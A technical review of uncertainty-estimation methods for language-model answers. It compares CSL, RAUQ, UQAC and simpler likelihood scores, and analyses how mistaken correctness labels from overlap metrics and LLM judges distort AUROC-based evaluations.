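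The experiments used five datasets with four to eight options per question. CommonsenseQA and QASC require everyday and basic scientific knowledge, MedQA comes from medical board exams, and RACE-m and RACE-h contain reading-comprehension questions from English exams in China. The table gives the AUROC averaged over these datasets.

| Model | Sum | Mean | TokenSAR | P(True) | CSL | CSL-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
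| LLaMA2-7B | 0.686 | 0.691 | 0.693 | 0.617 | 0.684 | 0.680 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.702 | 0.683 | 0.684 | 0.816 | 0.684 | 0.678 |
| Phi-4 | 0.700 | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.871 | 0.702 | 0.689 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.721 | 0.698 | 0.699 | 0.736 | 0.708 | 0.696 |

CSL's advantage over the simpler scores disappears. The plain sum and the mean each beat it in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. With every model, CSL does better than the mean on CommonsenseQA but worse on both reading-comprehension datasets.

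CSL also falls slightly below the mean with LLaMA2-7B, a close relative of the LLaMA2-13B model in the original study, so newer models can't be the whole explanation. The choice of attention heads may matter. Liu and colleagues do not describe how they chose the heads, and averaging all of them would weaken the method.

The task also differs from the one in the original study, where every answer was the model's own preferred one and the scores had to detect when it was wrong. Here most of the wrong answers are options that the model might never have written. A low probability anywhere in such an option is useful evidence against it, so a score that concentrates on a few tokens may discard information. Liu and colleagues warn that inserted options may not resemble what the model would generate, and they present the test as a complement to the usual one.

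They also compared the scores on generated answers to the QASC questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. CSL came third or fourth among the six scores, depending on the cutoff for a correct answer, and TokenSAR and the mean did better at every cutoff. This comparison covers only one dataset, but it is closer to the original setting, so the multiple-choice format cannot account for all of CSL's poor results.

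P(True) changed the most. It came last in every combination in the original study, but with the three newer models it beats CSL in 13 of 15. With Phi-4 on MedQA, its AUROC is 0.869, versus 0.656 for CSL. Liu and colleagues suggest that newer models are better at judging answers. The test may also favor P(True), since Kadavath and colleagues found that models judge answers from other sources better than their own. The improvement varies by dataset. With Qwen2.5-32B, P(True) reaches 0.90 on CommonsenseQA but only 0.56 and 0.53 on the two reading-comprehension sets. Even so, the results give operators with a recent open model good reason to test P(True) before adopting CSL.

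### The lack of independent replications

No independent group appears to have published a test of the full CSL method on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Kang and colleagues define CSL in their 2025 survey but leave it out of their experiments with LLaMA-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. They also list it among the methods that need no training, although choosing its attention heads requires labeled answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues discuss CSL as related work but omit it from their main results. LM-Polygraph makes CSL easy to run, but only without head selection.

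Recent results show that the simple scores remain strong competitors. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on three benchmarks, with the model answering questions directly. On one of them, the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.847, compared with 0.821 for perplexity and 0.757 for EigV, which measures disagreement among sampled answers. This agrees with the TriviaQA results for the older models, where the sum did better than both the mean and Deg. These results do not show whether attention weights would have improved the score further.

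The page *Code for "Contextualized Sequence Likelihood"* provides the exact answers that the three models generated, so another group could check the labels or add a missing baseline without generating new answers. Testing newer models requires new answers, new labels and access to the models' attention weights.

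## How errors in the correctness labels distort the results

The correctness labels used to compute AUROC and AUARC can be wrong. Few researchers can check thousands of answers by hand, so most get the labels from a correctness function, a rule or model that compares each answer with a reference answer. The evaluation treats these labels as true, so a mistake can change the result even when the confidence scores stay the same. The six answers used earlier to explain AUROC had a value of 0.889. If the correctness function wrongly rejects the right answer in position 4, AUROC rises to 1. If it wrongly rejects the one in position 1 instead, AUROC falls to 0.625.

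### Overlap, similarity and judges

The cheapest correctness functions count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this series has $L$ words, the answer $n$ and the reference $m$, the usual version of the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2L}{n+m}$$

According to *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025), several recent studies, including those by Kuhn and colleagues and Duan and colleagues, labelled an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference reached 0.5. With a one-word reference, no answer of more than three words can reach that threshold. The correct answer "A bothy is a house" is therefore labelled wrong, because it scores 0.33 against the reference "House", while the wrong date "November 9, 2019" is labelled correct, because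 it scores 0.67 against "November 9, 2018".

ROUGE-L recall divides $L$ by $m$ alone, which removes the penalty for long answers. But it gives a perfect score to "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" as the capital of Australia.

Embedding methods turn the model's answer and the reference answer into lists of numbers and measure how similar these are. BERTScore compares the texts token by token, while SentenceBERT uses one list for each text. Both methods can recognize a paraphrase, but they also tend to rate sentences with different key facts as similar, so they may mark "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as correct when the reference answer is "Canberra is the capital of Australia".

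A third option is to have another language model judge the answer. Farquhar and colleagues give this judge the question, the reference answer and the proposed answer, and ask whether the two answers mean the same thing. A judge handles paraphrases and long sentences better, but it still depends on the reference answer. If the reference answer to the Super Bowl question is "2017", a judge that follows the prompt will reject "2018", although both years are defensible.

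### Random errors and errors with a shared cause

Santilli and colleagues distinguish label errors that are unrelated to the confidence score from errors that depend on something the score also depends on.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of wrong answers among those labeled right, and $\beta$ the share of right answers among those labeled wrong. In a random pair with one answer from each group, both labels are correct with probability $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$. Both are mistaken with probability $\alpha\beta$, and the comparison then runs backwards. In the remaining pairs, the two answers are both right or both wrong, so a score unrelated to the label errors orders them by chance. The formula in the appendix by Santilli and colleagues simplifies to

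$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 0.1, true values of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. The gap narrows, but the better score stays ahead as long as $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1. In their main text, Santilli and colleagues call such an estimate "noisy" but unbiased. The account in their appendix is more accurate because the estimate moves toward 0.5 and only the order of the methods is preserved.

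Random label errors lower the measured AUROC more when few answers are wrong than when half are. Suppose a correctness function flips 5% of the labels at random. If half of 1,000 answers are right, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.77. If 920 are right, as on CoQA, the function labels 46 right answers and 76 wrong answers as wrong. More than a third of the answers labeled wrong are then right, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.69.

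Errors with a shared cause are worse because they can change which method ranks first. In this invented example, an answer counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score is at least 0.5, and W is a confidence score that ignores answer length.

| Answer | Reference | Words | ROUGE-L | Label | Truth | Rank by W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | 1 | 1.00 | Right | Right | 2 |
| The Danube | Volga | 2 | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |
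| William Butler Yeats | James Joyce | 3 | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
| It was Marie Curie | Marie Curie | 4 | 0.67 | Right | Right | 4 |
| The capital city of Kenya in East Africa is Nairobi | Nairobi | 10 | 0.18 | Wrong | Right | 1 |
| France won the 2006 World Cup in Berlin by beating Italy on penalties | Italy | 13 | 0.14 | Wrong | Wrong | 5 |

With the true labels, W has an AUROC of 0.89, and a score that ranks shorter answers higher has 0.56. With the overlap labels, W falls to 0.63 and the length score rises to 0.75. Only the answer about Nairobi is mislabeled, but that one error is enough to put the length score ahead of W. More data would not help if the labeling function kept marking long correct answers as wrong.

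Any score that falls with length, such as the sum of log-probabilities, can benefit in the same way. Santilli and colleagues suggest rare words as another possible shared cause, since they can raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the overlap with the reference. For example, an overlap function may reject "Argentina emerged victorious" when the reference is "Argentina won". Sequence likelihood then looks better because of the weakness that CSL is supposed to correct, so overlap labels are a poor basis for testing CSL.

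### A test with seven correctness functions

Santilli and colleagues tested how much label errors matter in practice by keeping the answers and confidence scores fixed and changing only the labels. They compared eight methods of measuring uncertainty under seven correctness functions. The answers came from four models (Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B) on TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and SimpleQA. The prompt asked the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence.

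The ranking of the methods changed with the correctness labels. Sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes changed rank the most. Answer length alone, in tokens or characters, was competitive when the labels came from overlap or embedding functions but came last when they came from model judges.

Because the functions disagreed, the researchers had four people assess each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B, 150 each to questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA. Two model-based functions agreed best with the people. One was Qwen2.5-72B, prompted to act as a judge, and the other was AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are factually consistent. ROUGE-L recall came next, when an answer counted as correct only if it contained every word of the reference. Most of the other functions did poorly, partly because the best threshold varied with the dataset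 and the length of the answers. A bad threshold could give nearly every answer the same label.

These findings are strong evidence against using ROUGE-L F1 for full-sentence answers. The effect should be smaller when worked examples lead the model to answer in a word or two. The instructions told the annotators to ignore their own knowledge and compare each answer only with the reference. Human labels of this kind can show whether a judge compares answers with the reference correctly, but they will repeat any error in the reference.

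### The labels in the CSL study

Lin and colleagues had LLaMA2-70B and GPT-3.5 rate every answer against the reference instead of using overlap labels. They turned each rating into right or wrong with a cutoff and used the two models' agreement as the label. To check these labels, they assessed 720 answers themselves, 80 for each combination of model and dataset. They set aside 20 answers as too hard to decide, usually because the reference was wrong or the question ambiguous. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched their own assessments.

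| Labels | CoQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges combined | 98.2 | 91.8 | 98.2 |
| LLaMA2-70B alone | 97.0 | 86.7 | 95.0 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 94.1 | 85.8 | 96.6 |

The figures may be too high because Lin and colleagues chose the cutoffs (0.2 for LLaMA2-70B and 0.6 for GPT-3.5) to fit the same 720 answers. The effect should be small because there were only two cutoffs.

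The CoQA figure is also less impressive than it looks, because a function that labeled every CoQA answer correct would match about 92% of the labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If we estimate chance agreement from the models' average accuracy, kappa is about 0.88 for CoQA, 0.84 for Natural Questions and 0.94 for TriviaQA.

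Studies with newer judges report similar levels of agreement. In *Shared Doubt* (2026), GPT-4.1 matched human labels on 90.3% of 279 answers in several languages. Kappa was 0.65 for Japanese and between 0.75 and 0.83 for the others, so a check in one language may not hold for another. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared GPT-4o with two people and GPT-5.5 on 200 judgments. Agreement among all four was 0.81 on a similar chance-corrected measure.

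Even the small error rate in the CoQA labels could matter. If the 1.8% of labels that are mistaken were spread randomly across the answers, about a fifth of the answers labeled wrong would be right. CSL's true average AUROC on CoQA would then be about 0.79 rather than 0.73. The same correction on Natural Questions, where 8.2% of labels are mistaken, would raise CSL from 0.76 to about 0.81, so the gap between the two datasets would shrink by about a third. This calculation is rough because 1.8% of the CoQA sample is only about four answers.

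### What happened when the judges disagreed

Lin and colleagues do not state how they labeled answers on which the two judges disagreed, but the base accuracies they report exclude two obvious rules. If both judges had to approve an answer, the combined labels could never give a higher accuracy than LLaMA2-70B's labels alone, but they do for LLaMA2-13B on CoQA (91.4% against 91.0%). If one approval were enough, the combined labels could never give a lower accuracy, but they do for Gemma-7B on Natural Questions (47.2% against 48.5%).

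They most likely left these answers out. If so, the agreement figures in the table imply that the judges disagreed on about 5% of the sampled answers for CoQA and TriviaQA and 13% for Natural Questions. The main results would then cover only the clearer cases, while a deployed system also has to handle the ambiguous ones.

Lin and colleagues repeated their tests with labels from LLaMA2-70B alone, which needs no such rule. CSL's AUROC with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions fell from 0.767 to 0.723, but CSL still beat the five rival scores in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The table shows averages over the three models on Natural Questions. The last column gives the share of each score's advantage over chance (AUROC minus 0.5) that remains with these labels.

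| Score | Both judges | LLaMA2-70B alone | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.693 | 0.668 | 87% |
| Mean | 0.721 | 0.680 | 81% |
| TokenSAR | 0.730 | 0.684 | 80% |
| Deg | 0.727 | 0.693 | 85% |
| CSL | 0.761 | 0.719 | 84% |

The change of labels affects some scores more than others, whereas extra random errors alone would leave every score with the same share. The sum keeps more than the mean with all three models, the mean's average lead over the sum shrinks from 0.028 to 0.012, and Deg overtakes TokenSAR. Perhaps this is because LLaMA2-70B treats longer answers differently or because the ambiguous answers are back in the test. The change of labels makes CSL's lead more credible, but it is a reason to distrust small differences between the other scores.

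### Labels that also choose the heads

CSL selects its attention heads using validation labels from the same judges that label the test set. If those judges tend to reject a certain kind of correct answer, the selection will favor heads that give such answers low scores. CSL will then do better on the test set by matching the judges' errors, which gives it an unfair advantage over scores that use no labels.

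Santilli and colleagues had the same problem with their trained probes and reported which function had labeled each probe's training data. The effect on CSL is probably limited, because the labels are used only to pick ten attention heads from about a thousand. One could measure it by choosing heads with one judge's labels and testing them with the other's, or by testing on answers labeled by people.

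### A judge from the same family

LLaMA2-70B also judged the answers of LLaMA2-13B, a smaller model from the same family. Related models may make the same mistakes. If the smaller model confidently gives a wrong answer and the larger one marks it correct despite the reference, every score based on log-probabilities looks better than it is. Santilli and colleagues warn about using one model both as the judge and as part of the uncertainty method. Their own human check has a milder form of this problem, since Qwen2.5-72B judged answers by Qwen2.5-7B.

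The CSL results show no clear sign of favoritism. On Natural Questions, switching from the combined labels to those from LLaMA2-70B alone raises the measured accuracy of LLaMA2-13B by only 0.3 percentage points, less than for Mistral-7B (0.8) or Gemma-7B (1.3). CSL's lead over the next-best method on this dataset is also smaller for LLaMA2-13B than for Mistral-7B. Neither comparison is conclusive, because LLaMA2-70B contributes to both sets of labels.

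Requiring a second judge from another company guards against errors that only one model family makes, but both judges can still make the same error. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared ratings from LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with human ratings. The judges' ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with each other but only 0.28 and 0.34 with the human ratings, and both judges were too generous on average. These figures come from small models on a rating task, so they do not apply directly to LLaMA2-70B and GPT-3.5. But they show why comparison with human labels is better evidence that the CSL labels are correct than agreement between the judges is.

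### Averaging over judges and avoiding them

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking by choosing favorable correctness labels. For each combination of model and question set, it checks whether a method is among the top three, first with results averaged over many judges and then with the correctness function that favors the method most.

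| Method | Top three, averaged judges | Top three, most favorable function |
|---|---|---|
| Sum for the greedy answer (G-NLL) | 38% | 69% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| Lowest token log-probability | 13% | 50% |
| Answer length alone | 31% | 56% |
| TokenSAR | 6% | 6% |

Answer length ranked in the top three in almost a third of cases even with averaged judges, but it came last under the judges in the study by Santilli and colleagues. The two studies used different models and prompts, and length may be a real sign of error in some settings. Their results also differ on AlignScore, which matched human labels well in one study but ranked methods differently from every other function in the other.

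Some label errors come from software faults. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used versions of ROUGE-2 and BLEU, two measures that compare short runs of words, return zero when either text is too short. The minimum is two words for ROUGE-2 and four for BLEU. Most reference answers in their question sets have one or two words, so these functions mark many perfect answers wrong.

For questions that need a judge, they recommend averaging AUROC over several judge models and prompts. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judge calls in their experiments cost about $40.

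The halving occurs because the spread of an average of random draws falls with the square root of the number of draws. It does not show that the average is close to the truth, because averaging does not remove an error that all the judges share. Averaging does have an advantage over the rule the CSL study apparently used, because it keeps the answers on which judges disagree.

Tasks with an exact check avoid errors in the correctness labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems, where unit tests decide whether the code works, and COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with constraints that a program can verify. On COLLIE, labels from most judges led to a very different ranking of the uncertainty methods than the exact check did. A text can satisfy every constraint without resembling the reference, and only the largest judges with an adapted prompt could handle such texts.

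They also propose two tests that need no correctness labels. One checks whether uncertainty is higher for questions designed to have no answer, and the other checks whether it rises as more words in a passage are shuffled. Both measure how a score changes when the input is bad, which is related to detecting wrong answers but not the same.

Elo ratings, a system from chess, combine the results of the many experiments. Each experiment is a game between two methods, and the one with the higher AUROC wins. A 400-point lead in rating means odds of about ten to one of winning a game. The size of a win doesn't affect the ratings, so a margin of 0.001 in AUROC counts as much as one of 0.1.

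With these methods, dividing by length made scores worse in nearly every setting except the shuffled passages. Weighting tokens by their importance to the meaning, as TokenSAR and SAR do, appeared to make scores worse in most settings. Other weighted likelihoods may have the same problem, but the experiments did not include CSL, and many of the tasks were code or constrained writing, which CSL's prompt was not designed for.

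## Attention-based scores that need no labeled data

CSL chooses its attention heads using labeled answers, which may not exist for a new task or model. RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), which Vazhentsev and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, also uses attention heads from the model that wrote the answer, but picks them by a fixed rule. It needs no labels, extra prompt or sampled answers.

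### How RAUQ works

The method began with the observation that some attention heads attend less to the preceding token when the model makes an error. When Vazhentsev and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait, the answer mentioned a falcon, but the reference answer is gloves and a dagger. One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where this attention fell sharply. Averaged over many answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the heads that usually attend to the preceding token did so less in wrong answers than in right ones. The difference was smaller for the token two places back and almost zero beyond that.

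RAUQ turns this into a score in five steps:

1. In each layer of the middle third of the model, compute every head's average attention from one answer token to the token before it. Keep the head with the highest average.
2. Set the confidence of the first token to its probability.
3. For each later token, mix its own probability with the confidence of the token before it, multiplied by the attention between the two.
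4. Average the logarithms of these confidences and reverse the sign. This is the layer's uncertainty.
5. Take the highest uncertainty among the layers as the score.

For one layer, with $p_i$ for the probability of token $i$ and $a_{i,i-1}$ for the selected head's attention from token $i$ to the one before it, the confidences are

$$c_1 = p_1, \qquad c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1}$$

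and the layer's uncertainty for an answer of $N$ tokens is

$$u = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log c_i$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of a token's own probability. At $\alpha = 1$, attention has no effect, and RAUQ ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. Vazhentsev and colleagues use 0.2 for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

Suppose the selected head gives the preceding token an attention of 0.5 each time in the two World Cup answers from earlier. For "France won it", the first token's confidence is 0.40. The second is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.34, and the third is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.32.

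| Answer | Token probabilities | Token confidences | RAUQ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France won it" (wrong) | 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.40, 0.34, 0.32 | 1.05 |
| "Argentina emerged victorious" (right) | 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.90, 0.40, 0.32 | 0.72 |

RAUQ ranks the right answer first, whereas the mean log-probability ranked it second. The low confidence in "France" carries over to the next two tokens, while the low probability of "emerged" has little effect because its weight is only 0.2.

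This depends on the country coming first. In "It was France", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4, the uncertainty is only 0.65. A drop in attention can compensate for this. If the attention at "France" falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the uncertainty rises to 0.94.

The formula also favors very short answers, even though it divides by length. The confidence of a one-token answer is simply that token's probability. In a longer answer, confidence falls from token to token even if every token has a probability of 1. With an attention of 0.5, it is 1 at the first token, 0.60 at the second and 0.44 at the third, and it levels off at 0.33. Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test answer length alone as a baseline, so it is unclear how much this affects their results.

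### Attention as a sign of error

CSL uses attention to identify which words are relevant to the question, and only each word's share of the attention matters. RAUQ instead uses the amount of attention directly, lowering the confidence when attention to the preceding token is low, whatever the token means.

Even when every token has a high probability, a drop in attention lowers RAUQ's confidence score. RAUQ can therefore flag some errors that a weighted likelihood cannot, such as "The capital is Sydney".

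It is less certain whether attention drops in such cases. Vazhentsev and colleagues checked the 20 TruthfulQA answers with the highest RAUQ uncertainty and the 20 with the lowest. Of the most uncertain answers, 95% were wrong, but so were half of the least uncertain ones, and most of these errors repeated common misconceptions. RAUQ seems to share this weakness with the other scores described so far.

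They propose that a model attends to the preceding token when the next one follows naturally from it, and relies more on general expectations when it makes something up. The comparison of right and wrong answers fits this explanation but does not test it. Attention to the preceding token may also depend on the kind of word, for example on whether a token begins or continues a name. Comparing right and wrong names in the same position would help separate the two explanations.

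### Results against simpler scores

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on nine models and twelve datasets: seven for question answering, three for summarization and two for translation into English. Their main measure, PRR, is the share of the possible gain in quality that a score achieves by rejecting doubtful outputs, calculated for rejecting up to half of the outputs. They measured quality by accuracy for multiple-choice questions and arithmetic, by COMET for translations and by AlignScore for everything else.

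The next table averages their detailed results over the four main models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Falcon 3 10B). Short answers have at most 20 tokens and come from TriviaQA, CoQA, SciQ and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Longer answers come from TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MedQUAD, a set of medical questions.

| Outputs | Sum of log-probabilities | Perplexity | SAR | RAUQ |
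|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers (4 datasets) | 0.500 | 0.416 | 0.426 | 0.495 |
| Longer answers (3) | 0.139 | 0.279 | 0.224 | 0.253 |
| Summaries (3) | 0.240 | 0.307 | 0.163 | 0.304 |
| Translations (2) | 0.370 | 0.408 | 0.379 | 0.457 |
| All twelve datasets | 0.323 | 0.353 | 0.302 | 0.380 |

RAUQ has the best average of any baseline, both overall and across the twelve datasets for each of the four models. Semantic entropy averages only 0.249.

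But RAUQ clearly beats both simple scores only in translation. It falls slightly behind the sum on short answers and behind perplexity on longer ones, and is about level with perplexity on summaries. Its overall lead comes largely from staying close to the better of the two on every kind of output, which is useful to someone who runs one system for many tasks. An operator who knows that all answers will be short could use the sum without doing worse on average. Correcting likelihood for length also helped most in translation, so a length-corrected likelihood would be a fairer comparison there, but the baselines do not include one.

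RAUQ's lead also depends on the measure. Averaged over the four models and three kinds of task, AUROC is 0.716 for RAUQ and 0.710 for perplexity.

None of the results tables, including those in the appendix, include CSL, so these experiments don't show which of the two attention-based scores is better. Both studies did use TriviaQA and CoQA. CSL had a higher AUROC than the sum on both datasets, while RAUQ's average PRR was slightly lower than the sum's (0.609 against 0.615, and 0.285 against 0.291). This is only weak evidence that CSL is better, because the studies used different models, measures and labels, and CSL used 1,000 labeled questions.

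The evidence for RAUQ is weaker for larger models. With Llama 3.1 70B, RAUQ was best on translations and tied with perplexity for best on summaries. On questions it had a PRR of 0.360, and eight of the other fourteen scores in the table were higher, including SAR at 0.382 and the plain sum at 0.364. Vazhentsev and colleagues nevertheless describe this result as second place.

### A different setting for instruction-tuned models

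For models trained to follow instructions, Vazhentsev and colleagues raise $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.9 and replace the token probability with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, minus the entropy of the next-token distribution. This quantity is zero when all tokens are equally likely and grows as probability concentrates on one token.

With these settings, RAUQ had an average PRR of 0.379 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, compared with 0.334 for perplexity. Most of that gap comes from using entropy, because the mean token entropy, which ignores attention, reached 0.365. The rest of the method added 0.014, which is not surprising because an $\alpha$ of 0.9 gives the part that involves attention a weight of only 0.1.

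RAUQ needs no labels to score an answer, but Vazhentsev and colleagues chose its settings partly by experiment. They chose the value of 0.2 using a small set of outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, taken from outside the test tasks, and kept it for all base models. They also compared results to choose between probability and entropy. Someone with a new kind of model has to trust that these choices work for that model or check them with labeled answers.

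### Which parts of RAUQ matter

The results for an older method, Attention Score, show how well attention works on its own. Vazhentsev and colleagues attribute the method to a 2024 paper by Sriramanan and colleagues and describe it as the average logarithm of the attention to preceding tokens, over both the prompt and the answer. They improved it in two steps and also tested RAUQ with parts removed. The table gives the average PRR over the twelve datasets for Llama 3.1 8B.

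| Score | Average PRR |
|---|---|
| Attention Score | 0.069 |
| Attention Score, answer tokens only | 0.101 |
| Attention Score, answer tokens only, with RAUQ's choice of heads | 0.144 |
| RAUQ without attention | 0.330 |
| Perplexity | 0.370 |
| RAUQ without carrying confidence from token to token | 0.388 |
| Full RAUQ | 0.413 |

Attention alone is a poor score, even with well-chosen heads. Adding it to the token probabilities raises PRR from 0.370 to 0.388, and carrying confidence forward from one token to the next adds another 0.025. Carrying confidence forward without attention does worse than perplexity. In that version, 80% of each token's confidence comes from the token before it, so new information has little effect.

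The choice of layers matters less. Using all layers instead of the middle third lowered PRR by 0.003 on the six datasets tested, and taking the median layer instead of the most uncertain one lowered it by 0.001 on all twelve. Replacing the average of the logarithms with their sum lowered PRR much more, to 0.198.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tried three ways of comparing each attention weight with the head's usual level, which should help if a sudden drop in attention is the warning sign. All three lowered the average PRR, the best of them to 0.366. Much of that loss comes from CNN/DailyMail, a set of news summaries on which RAUQ's PRR is 0.452 in the main results but 0.157 and 0.189 in two other tables for the same model. Without that dataset, the best variant averages 0.390 and RAUQ 0.410. The plain level of attention therefore seems to work at least as well as the drop that inspired the method.

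### Choosing heads with labels adds little

RAUQ selects its attention heads separately for each answer. To test whether labels would help, Vazhentsev and colleagues used 100 labeled outputs per task to choose one fixed head in each layer. The average PRR was 0.394 with the fixed heads and 0.395 with RAUQ's automatic selection.

For CSL, by contrast, about three-fifths of the advantage over equal weights depended on labels for the same kind of question. A likely reason for the difference is that RAUQ only needs heads that attend to the preceding token, and the same heads tend to do so on any text. In layers 12 and 13 of Llama 3.1 8B, the rule picked the same head for every CoQA answer and every translation in one of the test sets. CSL needs heads that attend to the words relevant to a question, which are harder to identify without labels.

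Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore overstate somewhat when they call these heads "uncertainty-aware". The rule selects heads for high attention to the preceding token, not for sensitivity to errors. It works because a head that never attends to the preceding token can't show a drop in that attention.

### The cost of computing RAUQ

In the timing tests described earlier, RAUQ added 0.3% to generation time, while semantic entropy added 450% and SAR added 820%. CSL has to process a second prompt, so it must add more time than RAUQ.

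The 0.3% covers only the calculation after the attention weights are available. The total would be higher for an operator who has to switch to slower attention code to get them.

### Tracing a final answer back through its reasoning

When a model reasons step by step, its final answer often has a probability close to 1 given the reasoning before it, even if an early step was a guess. Ideally, the confidence score would average over all the ways the reasoning could have gone, but there are too many to compute.

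UQAC, the method from *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, uses attention to find the few tokens that the answer depends on:

1. Start from the tokens of the final answer and read their attention to earlier tokens. Reduce the weights on the ten nearest tokens, set the weight on the first token of the prompt to zero, and rescale.
2. For each answer token, keep the 16 heads with the most concentrated attention and take the highest weight that any of them gives to each earlier token.
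3. Select up to three reasoning tokens with the highest total weight, leaving out common words.
4. Repeat from the selected tokens until the trail reaches the question.
5. Keep at most ten of the collected tokens, those whose internal representations are most similar to the answer's.
6. Compute the joint probability of these tokens and the answer. Then replace one token at a time with any alternative that had a probability above 0.01, and add the probability of reaching the same answer that way.

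Suppose Tom has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2. The model writes that he had 12 pens and concludes that 10 are left. Once "12" is in place, the answer "10" may have a probability of 0.99. If UQAC traces attention from the answer back to "12", which had a probability of 0.90, the joint probability is 0.891. The model could also have written "7" instead of "12", with a probability of 0.08, but it would then have answered "10" only 5% of the time, which adds 0.004. UQAC's confidence is the sum, about 0.90, which is lower than 0.99 because it includes the uncertainty about the multiplication.

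The method's developers tested it on nine instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using problems from GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and BBH (a mix of logic, mathematics and common-sense tasks). The table gives AUROC averaged over the models.

| Score | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | 0.667 | 0.790 | 0.636 |
| Probability of the final answer, given the reasoning | 0.607 | 0.739 | 0.661 |
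| UQAC | 0.613 | 0.695 | 0.667 |

On both sets of mathematical problems, the probability of the whole response separates right from wrong answers better than UQAC does. The UQAC paper attributes this to length, since wrong solutions tend to be longer, which agrees with the earlier results on mathematical solutions. Length does not explain the second row, where tracing the answer back improves on the final answer's own probability by only 0.006 on GSM8K and BBH, and does worse on MATH. UQAC's main advantage is better calibration, meaning that its values are closer to the observed accuracy.

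The paper also tests what attention contributes by skipping steps 1 to 4 and selecting tokens from the whole response by similarity alone. Averaged over three small models, this lowered AUROC by 0.010 on GSM8K, 0.018 on MATH and 0.014 on BBH, so attention helps a little, but the method's performance depends mostly on similarity.

Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, tested UQAC on two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, using Chinese college-entrance mathematics and questions about cause and effect. They measured negative log-likelihood, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the actual outcome. UQAC did worse than the plain average of the token probabilities in three of the four combinations of model and question set, and by a wide margin on the causal questions with Qwen3-8B (2.27 against 0.55; lower is better).

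Mao and Venkat's own method resembles RAUQ but works with whole reasoning steps, mixing each step's confidence with the confidence carried over from earlier steps. It did better than UQAC on the same measure in all four combinations. However, its "attention" comes from multiplying the tokens' vectors directly, not from the model's attention heads, and they do not report AUROC. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether attention heads help to rank answers.

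A scorer trained on labeled data can learn to recognize a sound chain of reasoning. In *ChainUQ*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train such a scorer on a model's internal representations and a stronger model's judgments of each step, and report an average relative gain of 3.1% in AUROC over earlier methods.

### Two kinds of hallucination

In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) distinguish extrinsic errors, which a model makes because it lacks knowledge, from intrinsic errors, in which it departs from the text in its prompt. They tested RAUQ and several variants on both kinds, using six instruction-tuned models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters. One variant replaces the attention to the preceding token with the average attention to all input tokens.

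Semantic entropy was best at detecting extrinsic errors. When a model has to invent an answer about something that does not exist, its samples tend to differ. Sampling did poorly on intrinsic errors, and scores that use attention to the input did best. On passages that contradict themselves, Qwen 2.5 7B gave consistent answers, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469, no better than chance. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.504, RAUQ 0.709, and the RAUQ variant that uses attention to the input 0.722.

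This is the clearest case where attention provides information that the probabilities lack, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Hajji and colleagues chose $\alpha$ for RAUQ and its variants by maximizing AUROC on the same benchmarks they report, while perplexity has no setting to tune. The contradictory passages also have no valid answer, so a correct response has to recognize the conflict, and part of the signal may come from the different form of such responses.

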